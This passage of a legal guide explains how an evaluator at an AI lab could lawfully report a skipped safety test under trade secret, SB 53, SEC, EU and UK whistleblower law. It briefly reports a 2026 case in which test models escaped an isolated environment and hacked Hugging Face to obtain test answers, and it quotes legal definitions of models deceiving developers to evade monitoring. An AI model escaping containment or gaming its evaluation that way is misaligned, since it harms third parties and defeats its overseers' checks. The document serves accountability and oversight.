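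| | Cafasso | Erhart |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Nearly 11 gigabytes, or tens of thousands of pages | Selected audit files, regulators' letters and account records |
| Method of selection | She read file names and copied whole folders without opening any document | He said that he had opened every document for his work and that each one supported a specific allegation |
| Other material taken | Legal advice, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a secrecy order | Customers' Social Security numbers |
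| Contract claim | The company won without a trial and recovered legal fees | The judge left the claim to a jury, which rejected it |

The Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in a public policy exception to confidentiality agreements but did not decide whether to adopt one. Cafasso would have lost either way, because she had not shown that she needed to take so many documents. The judges said her contact with government investigators did not excuse how much she took. Her fraud claim also failed, because the conduct she described looked more like a breach of contract than a false claim for government money. The evaluator could face the same objection over Lab A's broken promise.

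Bashant adopted the exception that the Ninth Circuit had left open. She reasoned that whistleblowers often need documents to prove their allegations, and that regulators need them to decide which tips to pursue. Taking copies can also prevent an employer from destroying evidence. But the whistleblower must justify what they took, and a jury usually decides whether taking it was reasonably necessary.

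Other judges have been less sympathetic. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents because some might help to expose wrongdoing. It reasoned that allowing this would make most confidentiality agreements worthless. Ellis and colleagues find this decision hard to reconcile with *Erhart*. The facts may partly explain the difference, since Erhart had argued that his employer might destroy the evidence and the employee in *Jennings* had not.

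A court can also let employees keep only some of the documents they took. In a 2015 case about Medicare fraud that Ellis and colleagues describe, the judge let employees keep the files reasonably related to their claim. They had to destroy the rest and give their employer a list of everything they had taken.

Erhart's case reached a jury in 2022, seven years after he sued. According to *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023), the jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims and awarded him $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation. Bashant refused to order a new trial. The verdict shows that an insider who selects documents carefully can defeat a determined employer's claims. It is a weaker guide to which documents an insider may take, because jurors could have rejected the contract claim for other reasons, such as a lack of damage to the bank.

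### What the evaluator should copy, leave and record

The evaluator should speak to an attorney before copying anything. The case for copying is strongest if the attorney thinks the report needs proof, or if there is a real risk that Lab A will destroy the memo. Even then, the evaluator should copy only the page that records the skipped test, take it from a folder they already use for work, and give it directly to the attorney. They should copy the whole page so that Lab A can't accuse them of altering it. The attorney can cover the launch date and the computing power before showing the page to anyone else.

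The evaluator should leave alone the other 11 pages, any legal advice or personal data, and any folders they have no work reason to open. They should not send anything to a personal account or a relative for safekeeping. Erhart eventually won, but he spent years defending his email to his mother. The evaluator also should not delete anything from a work laptop, even to hide their own research, or log in after their access ends.

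A written record can replace much of the copying. It should contain no trade secrets, and the evaluator should write it for the attorney:

> 4 June. I opened the release memo in my team's folder while preparing the evaluation summary. One page records that nobody ran the promised test. I suspect deception because the company tells customers that it runs this test before every release. I have copied nothing and told nobody.

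Later entries should list anything the evaluator copies, why they copied it and everyone who receives it. If the evaluator fears that Lab A will destroy the memo, they should also record what caused that fear.

If an investigator who reads the report asks for more documents, the evaluator should not go back for them without legal advice. An article from the Federal Bar Association (2016) warns whistleblowers that the government will want everything, but adds, "do not expect its support if your retrieval is challenged". The evaluator's attorney can instead tell the investigator which file to demand from Lab A.

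## Choosing a US authority for an AI safety report

The evaluator's attorney can advise them, but only a public authority can investigate or penalise Lab A. The federal immunity covers a confidential report to any federal, state or local official, so the evaluator has many to choose from. They also need an authority with power over the breach, and a law that prohibits Lab A from punishing them for reporting to it.

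No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The most relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

### How SB 53 makes some broken promises unlawful

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and breaking a promise to another company is not in itself illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, described the resulting gap three months before SB 53 became law. It noted that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and break no existing law. Most whistleblower statutes would not protect an employee who reported that.

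The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) closes part of the gap. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

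The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Whether Lab A broke this law depends on where it made its promise:

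- If Lab A is a large developer and its published framework includes the test, skipping the test is a violation.
- If the promise appears only in a blog post, skipping the test doesn't breach the framework. But falsely claiming to have run it could be unlawful if the test concerns catastrophic risk.
- If Lab A made the promise only in a private contract with Lab B, SB 53 probably doesn't apply.

Lab A might reply that it had already dropped the test from its framework. The law gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the lab's website could still list the test on release day. An evaluator who reasonably relied on the published version would have grounds to suspect a violation. The report should give the date the evaluator read that version.

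It can also be hard to tell whether a company is covered. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. The evaluator may know how much computing power Lab A used, but that figure could be a trade secret. The report can leave it out and state that Lab A appears to meet the definition, and the authority can ask the company for the figure.

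### Who may report, and to whom

Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects reports to:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee; and
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It probably means California's, because the law requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature an annual report about these disclosures. The US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. Whether a member of Congress would is less certain. Journalists, independent safety organisations and rivals are not on the law's list of recipients.

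The section protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. Other employees must rely on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to any government agency of any violation of law, including SB 53, but not warnings about lawful dangers. Neither section expressly covers contractors.

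LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, though a court could limit coverage to people who handle catastrophic risks. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities has a strong claim to be covered, unlike one who tests only whether a chatbot is polite.

Being covered by section 1107.1 matters even when the report concerns a clear violation, because that section lacks the exception for trade secret rules in section 1102.5. If Lab A dismissed the evaluator for showing a secret to the Attorney General, being covered would strengthen the evaluator's case.

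Section 1107.1 also forbids a frontier developer to enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Lab A could not use the NDA to stop a covered evaluator from going to the Attorney General, but it could still enforce the NDA if the evaluator called Lab B.

#### The threshold for reporting a danger

A risk is "catastrophic" under SB 53 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of three things:

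- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not qualify either, however large. Insiders rarely know how many people a new kind of failure might hurt, so the threshold could discourage them from reporting.

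These objections apply to reports of danger. Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports that Lab A broke its framework needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and doesn't have to show that anyone might die. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

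Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law also isn't fully protected from trade secret claims. Suppose Lab A's unreleased model gets an alarming score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but Lab A has followed its framework. A covered evaluator can warn the Attorney General, and Lab A can't enforce the NDA to prevent it. But the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so Lab A might still bring a trade secret claim over the score. The evaluator could argue that the lawsuit is illegal retaliation under state law, but state law probably can't defeat a federal claim. The evaluator would be safer describing the danger without the score and naming the document that contains the score.

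### The incident channel

SB 53 created a separate channel at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) for critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; and
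- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Any member of the public, possibly including someone at a rival, may also report an incident. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal for confidential reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

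The portal is the wrong place for the evaluator's report because a skipped test isn't a critical safety incident. Section 1107.1 doesn't list OES as a recipient, but LawAI points out that OES is a government agency, so the general whistleblower law should protect an employee who tells it about a violation.

### What happens to a secret after the report

Competitors might try to obtain a report once an authority has it. SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state records. The exemption doesn't mention reports from other employees, so their attorneys should check whether a different exemption applies before sending a trade secret.

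The Attorney General and OES may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they may still forward a report that contains a trade secret. Their annual public summaries may not include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

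LawAI warns that the law sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports to outside authorities. A whistleblower can avoid much of this problem by leaving trade secrets out of the report, since Lab A will often have the proof itself. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

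### Are the penalties large enough?

A large developer that breaks its framework, or misleads people about it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for. LawAI contrasts this with the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is at most $10,000 per violation. Even $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and $10,000 is unlikely to affect its decisions.

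A lawsuit by the employee is a greater deterrent, as LawAI acknowledges. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. The section preserves remedies under other California laws, though Luskin complains that it doesn't mention back pay or damages. A jury awarded Charles Erhart $1 million for retaliation by his former employer, which is 100 times the maximum fine.

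LawAI's criticism of the authorities' powers is harder to answer. OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. An employee could therefore report a danger that breaks no law to the right office, and no action might follow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects.

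Supporters reply that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the government ways to check them. On this view, lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch consider the whistleblower protections inadequate as written but think the state could improve them by interpreting the law generously.

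The supporters' argument is a reasonable defence of the modest penalties for developers but a poor one of the $10,000 fine, because a law that depends on evidence from insiders needs to protect them.

### How the channels worked in 2026

The first large test came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment, and they had escaped and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

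In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why OpenAI might not have had to report the breach to the state. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require serious harm, which the breach hadn't caused. The fourth requires deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it was debatable whether the breach involved either. They mainly object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets those conditions.

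At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agency later said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

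State attorneys general were more active. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. An attorney general can therefore investigate an event that no company had to report.

Insiders may still have information that investigators lack. OpenAI let outside researchers study the incident, but only over an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Employees could have told an attorney general about the activity in May and how well the safeguards had worked.

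In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged a breach more like Lab A's. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. Outsiders can notice a missing document on a website, but they usually can't tell that a company skipped an internal test, so enforcing a promise to run such tests depends much more on employees.

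There are no official figures yet on how many employees have used SB 53. The Attorney General and OES must produce annual summaries starting in January 2027.

### New York

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, defines critical safety incidents exactly as California's does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so it has the same problem with events like the Hugging Face breach. Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

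For an insider, New York's general whistleblower law may matter more. LawAI describes it as broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Significant harm to a single person can be enough.

The evaluator's protection against dismissal depends on which state's law applies, not just on where the report is sent. California's whistleblower laws cover employees whose contracts are governed by California law. An evaluator who works in New York could report Lab A to California's Attorney General and have the federal immunity, but would probably need New York law to challenge a dismissal. If the report concerned a danger that broke no law, New York law might protect the evaluator's job, but it would not extend the immunity to any trade secrets in the report.

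### The SEC and listed developers

Securities law can also help if a developer misleads its investors. This route became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic became a listed company. Listed companies must disclose a lot about their business and its risks, so a false claim about safety testing is more likely to appear in a document that the SEC oversees.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. Luskin notes that it covers reports to federal regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress, and that its remedies include reinstatement and back pay with interest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds protection for people who report to the SEC. Neither law requires the reported conduct to pose a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

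If Lab A is listed and its annual report tells investors that it runs the promised test before every release, the evaluator could report that statement to the SEC as possibly misleading. The SEC could then investigate and penalise Lab A, but it would focus on whether the omission mattered to investors. If Lab A had told investors nothing about testing, the evaluator would have little to report.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases, and it accepts anonymous tips through an attorney. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. The evaluator should not count on a quick response or a reward.

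### Proposed federal protections

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Workers would not have to identify a broken law, and the danger would not have to meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' claims into private arbitration.

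Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far. They point out that federal law has used the danger standard for government employees for decades. They also think the bill does not address some of the pressures on AI insiders.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass and was still working on in early December. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on that draft that would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

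Three major frontier AI bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. That would give insiders a federal authority with clearer responsibility for AI safety, but an evaluator deciding where to report today can't rely on any of these proposals.

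### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to learn what an AI reporting office should offer. They drew a random sample from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's public lists of notable cases. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts about each case. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

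Where the sources left a fact unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range:

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |

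These numbers are of limited use to the evaluator because the sample includes only successful whistleblowers, most of whom were well known. People who complain quietly and get the problem fixed rarely appear on such lists, and neither do people who are ignored. The retaliation rate among whistleblowers in general could therefore be higher or lower. Beri and Baker also think the sample undercounts anonymous reports.

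The move towards outside recipients is better supported, because an earlier study of whistleblowers also found it. This pattern suggests that many insiders report to outsiders after a first report fails. By then they may be angry or frightened, and could easily call a friend at a rival. The evaluator should therefore choose the next authority before making the first report.

Beri and Baker recommend rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, enough staff to process tips, and an office that advises people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. The evidence for rewards comes mostly from other research, since few people in their sample could have received one. The advice office would be particularly useful for AI, where an employee may not know whether a late change to a model requires the company to repeat a test. Until such an office exists, the evaluator needs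 a private attorney.

### The evaluator's choice

Assume that Lab A is a large developer, employs the evaluator in California and includes the test in its published framework. The evaluator could then consider five recipients:

| Recipient | Best suited to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | A breach of the framework, or a misleading statement about it | Investigate, and sue for up to $1 million per violation |
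| Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | Review the report and pass it to other authorities |
| SEC | A misleading statement to investors | Investigate, penalise the company and reward the whistleblower |
| Federal Trade Commission | A misleading statement to customers | Investigate and act against the deception |
| Lab A's internal channel | A breach that managers can still correct | Investigate and run the missing test |

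The evaluator should ask their attorney to send a confidential report to the California Attorney General, the only official who can sue Lab A for breaking its framework. The federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and a suspected violation of SB 53 qualifies. If the evaluator is a covered employee, SB 53 also protects them from retaliation, prevents Lab A from enforcing the NDA over the report, and exempts the report from public records requests.

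The evaluator could reasonably use the internal channel first if Lab A had not yet released the model. SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from covered employees, send the employee monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter. But LawAI warns that a company can often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people knew about the problem. Lab A has already released this model, so the evaluator would gain less by warning it first, and the law doesn't require the evaluator to do so.

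The report could be:

> According to Lab A's published framework, as I read it on 2 June, the company runs this test before every release. Lab A released its current model without running the test, and an internal release memo records this. I suspect a violation of SB 53. My job includes assessing catastrophic risks from Lab A's models. Please keep this report confidential.

The attorney can send the report without naming the evaluator, though the description of the job narrows down who could have written it. That description is worth including because it supports the evaluator's claim to be a covered employee. The report mentions the memo so that investigators know what to request, but leaves out the computing power, test scores and next launch date.

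If Lab A has also misled investors, the attorney can send the SEC a version of the report that covers what Lab A told them. If SB 53 doesn't apply to Lab A but Lab A deceived its customers, the Federal Trade Commission is the better choice. The federal immunity doesn't cover reports to foreign officials, so the European Union's AI reporting tool is not a substitute.

SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate an employee's report or reply to it. If nothing happens, the evaluator's attorney can follow up or approach another authority with power over the breach. An official's failure to respond doesn't permit the evaluator to tell Lab B.

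## How European and British law treat the same disclosure

US law protects an insider who gives a trade secret to someone on a short list of permitted recipients. In 2016, the year Congress enacted this immunity, the European Union adopted *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. It instead requires member states to excuse some whistleblowers because of their purpose, whoever received the secret. A second directive, from 2019, gives stronger protection to insiders who use particular channels. Britain has its own whistleblowing statute and a rule that judges developed in the 19th century.

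### Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive

Under Article 5(b), a court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant acted "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and to protect the general public interest. The conduct revealed need not be illegal, so Lab A's broken promise might qualify even if the promise was voluntary. The exception also covers acquiring and using a secret, whereas the main clause of the US immunity covers only disclosure. An insider who told a journalist or an independent safety organisation could rely on the Article 5(b) exception.

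However, Article 5(b) blocks only the directive's own remedies. Lab A might still sue for breach of the NDA under national contract law, or dismiss the evaluator.

The exception was controversial. According to Abazi (2016), the European Commission's first proposal paid little attention to whistleblowers, and the European Parliament pushed for more. German industry and employers' groups objected in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the protection was "unduly strong", while other critics thought it too weak. IP-Watch's *EU Council Green Lights Trade Secrets Directive* (2016) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, expected national authorities to decide whether a disclosure had been necessary to expose the wrongdoing. Article 5(b) doesn't mention necessity, but the neighbouring exception for telling workers' representatives does, so an insider could argue for a broader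 reading.

The directive's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, also affect whether a skipped test is a trade secret. Under recital 14, information is commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the owner's business or financial interests. Lab A could argue that losing customers over the skipped test is that kind of harm. But the recital also refers to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, and it is hard to describe hiding a broken safety promise from customers as a legitimate interest.

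Recital 20 limits the exception to "directly relevant" wrongdoing. It also lets a court excuse an insider who was mistaken but had every reason to believe in good faith that the exception applied. The US immunity is more predictable on this point because it expressly covers a suspected violation.

### Could the exception cover a call to a rival?

The wording of Article 5(b) does not exclude disclosure to a competitor. Sandeen (2020) treats the free flow of information as the rule and trade secret protection as the exception, which would support a broad reading of Article 5(b). The insider would still have to show that they told the competitor in order to protect the public.

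Suppose Lab A and Lab B rely on the same software to block requests for help with biological weapons. Lab A discovers that the software fails, fixes its own copy and tells nobody. An insider who described the failure to Lab B's security team could plausibly claim the exception, because Lab B could protect the public by fixing its own model.

The evaluator's case is much weaker if they disclose to Lab B rather than to an authority, because an authority may be able to make Lab A run the missing test and Lab B can't. Giving Lab A's training details to Lab B would not help the public, and a court would doubt the evaluator's purpose even more if Lab B had offered them a job.

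No European or British court appears to have decided whether a whistleblower may give a trade secret to a competitor. Ali (2025) notes that there are few decisions on trade secrets and whistleblowing at all, because many companies settle to protect their secrets and reputations. The theoretical possibility that the law allows telling a rival is therefore a poor reason for the evaluator to risk their job.

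### The order of channels in the Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn through their work about breaches of EU law in certain areas. They include contractors, job applicants and former employees. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it, and they must use one of three routes:

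- an internal report, through a channel at the organisation;
- an external report, to a competent authority; or
- a public disclosure, under stricter conditions.

Member states must encourage insiders to report internally first if the organisation can deal with the breach and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. But an insider may go straight to an authority. The authority normally has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

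Public disclosure is protected if the insider has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. An insider can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

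An insider who meets these conditions has broader protection than the US immunity provides. They incur no liability "of any kind" for the report, including under an NDA, as long as they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the report includes a trade secret, Article 21(7) makes the disclosure lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. An employer can't avoid these rules by contract.

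Under the directive, an insider also isn't liable for obtaining the information unless the way they obtained it was itself a crime. US judges have disagreed on this question. Copying the memo page in breach of company policy would therefore be much less risky than hacking into a colleague's account. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

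The directive has no test of motive, as the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk pointed out to the European Court of Human Rights. An evaluator who reports a breach out of anger can therefore still qualify for protection.

#### Why a rival isn't one of the routes

A private call to Lab B is not an internal report or a report to an authority. Nor is it a public disclosure, which the directive defines as making information available in the public domain. If the evaluator lawfully went public, Lab B could read the information like anyone else, but the evaluator could not share it privately with Lab B first.

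A contractor who tests models for both labs could argue from the directive's wording that telling Lab B's hotline about Lab A is an internal report. Companies may open their internal channels to contractors, and the directive covers breaches at any organisation the insider has contact with through work. A court would probably reject this argument, since the directive encourages internal reports where the organisation can deal with the breach, and Lab B can't correct a breach at Lab A.

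### AI Act breaches and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. In the version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This explicit protection began on 2 August 2026. Earlier reports could qualify for protection only if they also concerned an area such as product safety or consumer protection, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

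Skipping a test doesn't automatically breach the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and to assess and reduce those risks. The evaluator could reasonably suspect a violation if Lab A needed the test to meet these duties, but the Act might not apply if the test was an extra that Lab A had promised only to Lab B. In a guide for whistleblowers on an AI Act website, Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether whistleblower protection covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. This matters less here because Lab A has released its model.

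The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to its source code. These powers took effect in August 2026, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. A report may therefore lead to a private discussion with Lab A before any formal investigation.

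The office launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. They can then answer questions and follow the case through a secure inbox without revealing who they are.

*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI had advised on the tool's policies, so it isn't fully independent, but it acknowledged that it couldn't verify the protections in practice.

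People outside the EU can use the tool too, but the directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their working relationship. An evaluator in California would have only the tool's confidentiality to rely on.

The whistleblower tool is for individuals, so Lab B can't use it. Companies can file complaints about some AI systems through the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they must identify themselves. For general-purpose models, the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* accepts complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. Lab B could use that channel only if it had built something on Lab A's model.

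### Recipient and motive in Halet v. Luxembourg

The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in both Ireland and the UK. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, considered how far that freedom protects whistleblowers in the case of Raphaël Halet. Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 confidential documents, including 14 tax returns of multinational companies. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him.

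In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied six criteria from an earlier case:

- whether the insider had another channel;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- whether the insider acted in good faith; and
- how severe the punishment was.

The court's Grand Chamber found by 12 votes to 5 that Luxembourg had violated Halet's freedom of expression (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg*).

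Two of the criteria would count heavily against a call to a rival. Under the case law the court restated, an insider should tell a superior or a competent authority first and the public only as a last resort, and a rival is none of these. The court also gives less protection to people who act from a personal grievance or expect a personal advantage, including money. An evaluator who hoped for a job at Lab B would therefore get less protection, even if everything they said was true.

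Halet's victory doesn't give whistleblowers a general right to reveal secrets. Luxembourg's government had argued that his documents added little to an earlier leak of 45,000 pages, and five judges dissented from the ruling in his favour. The test depends on the facts of each case, so its outcome would be harder for the evaluator to predict than the outcome of a report to an authority under the Whistleblower Directive.

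### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before member states had to implement the Whistleblower Directive. Its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers from dismissal and other mistreatment. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing such as a crime, a danger to health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation. A contract can create a legal obligation, so the Act might apply even if Lab A had made its promise only in a contract with Lab B.

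The conditions become stricter as the information goes further from the employer:

| Recipient | What the worker needs, besides the reasonable belief above |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer | Only that the worker is seeking legal advice |
| A prescribed person (a regulator or other body on an official list) | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
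| Anyone else | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no purpose of personal gain, and a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances |

For the last group, the worker must usually also have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. That condition doesn't apply if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious. In either case, a tribunal deciding whether the disclosure was reasonable must consider who received it.

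Under the Act, a worker can report directly to a competitor as an ordinary recipient only if the wrongdoing is mainly the competitor's own conduct or legal responsibility. If the evaluator discovered that Lab B's released model was dangerous, they could tell Lab B. But Lab A is responsible for the skipped test, so a report to Lab B about it would have to meet the strictest conditions. The evaluator would have to explain why they told a company that could profit from the information rather than a regulator.

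The Act makes an NDA void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. But it doesn't give complete immunity from trade secret claims, so an insider may also need to rely on the older rule about iniquity.

### No confidence in iniquity

English judges have long refused to enforce secrecy about serious wrongdoing, which they call "iniquity". *Gartside v Outram* (1856) concerned an employer accused of falsifying sales notes to cheat customers. The court held that an employee could leave and report the fraud to those customers.

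*Initial Services Ltd. v. Putterill and Another* (Denning, Salmon and Winn, 1967) concerned a wider disclosure. A laundry company's sales manager had resigned and given its documents to a newspaper, alleging that laundries had agreed to keep prices up. Lord Denning held that the rule could extend beyond fraud and crime to any misconduct that ought to be disclosed to others in the public interest. He also thought that the recipient should have a proper interest in the information. Such a recipient would often be an authority, but sometimes the press.

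The rule gives an insider the best argument in English law for telling a competitor, if the competitor is also the victim of the wrongdoing. Suppose Lab A and Lab B had agreed by contract to run the same test, and Lab A falsely certified to Lab B that it had done so. Lab B would resemble the deceived customers in *Gartside* and would have a proper interest in learning that the certificate was false, but not in learning Lab A's training details.

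A rival that accepts a secret without being deceived in that way can become liable itself. Pinsent Masons describes a case in which someone gave a dairy's invoices to a competing dairy. The High Court held that the competitor owed the same duty of confidence because it knew the invoices were confidential and knew how they had been obtained. The case didn't involve whistleblowing, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat a genuine warning.

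The iniquity rule still matters now that the UK has implemented the Trade Secrets Directive. Potter Clarkson's *Strictly confidential* explains that the common law and the newer rules operate side by side. The UK's 2018 regulations don't repeat the exceptions in Article 5 of the Directive.

### If the evaluator worked in Dublin or London

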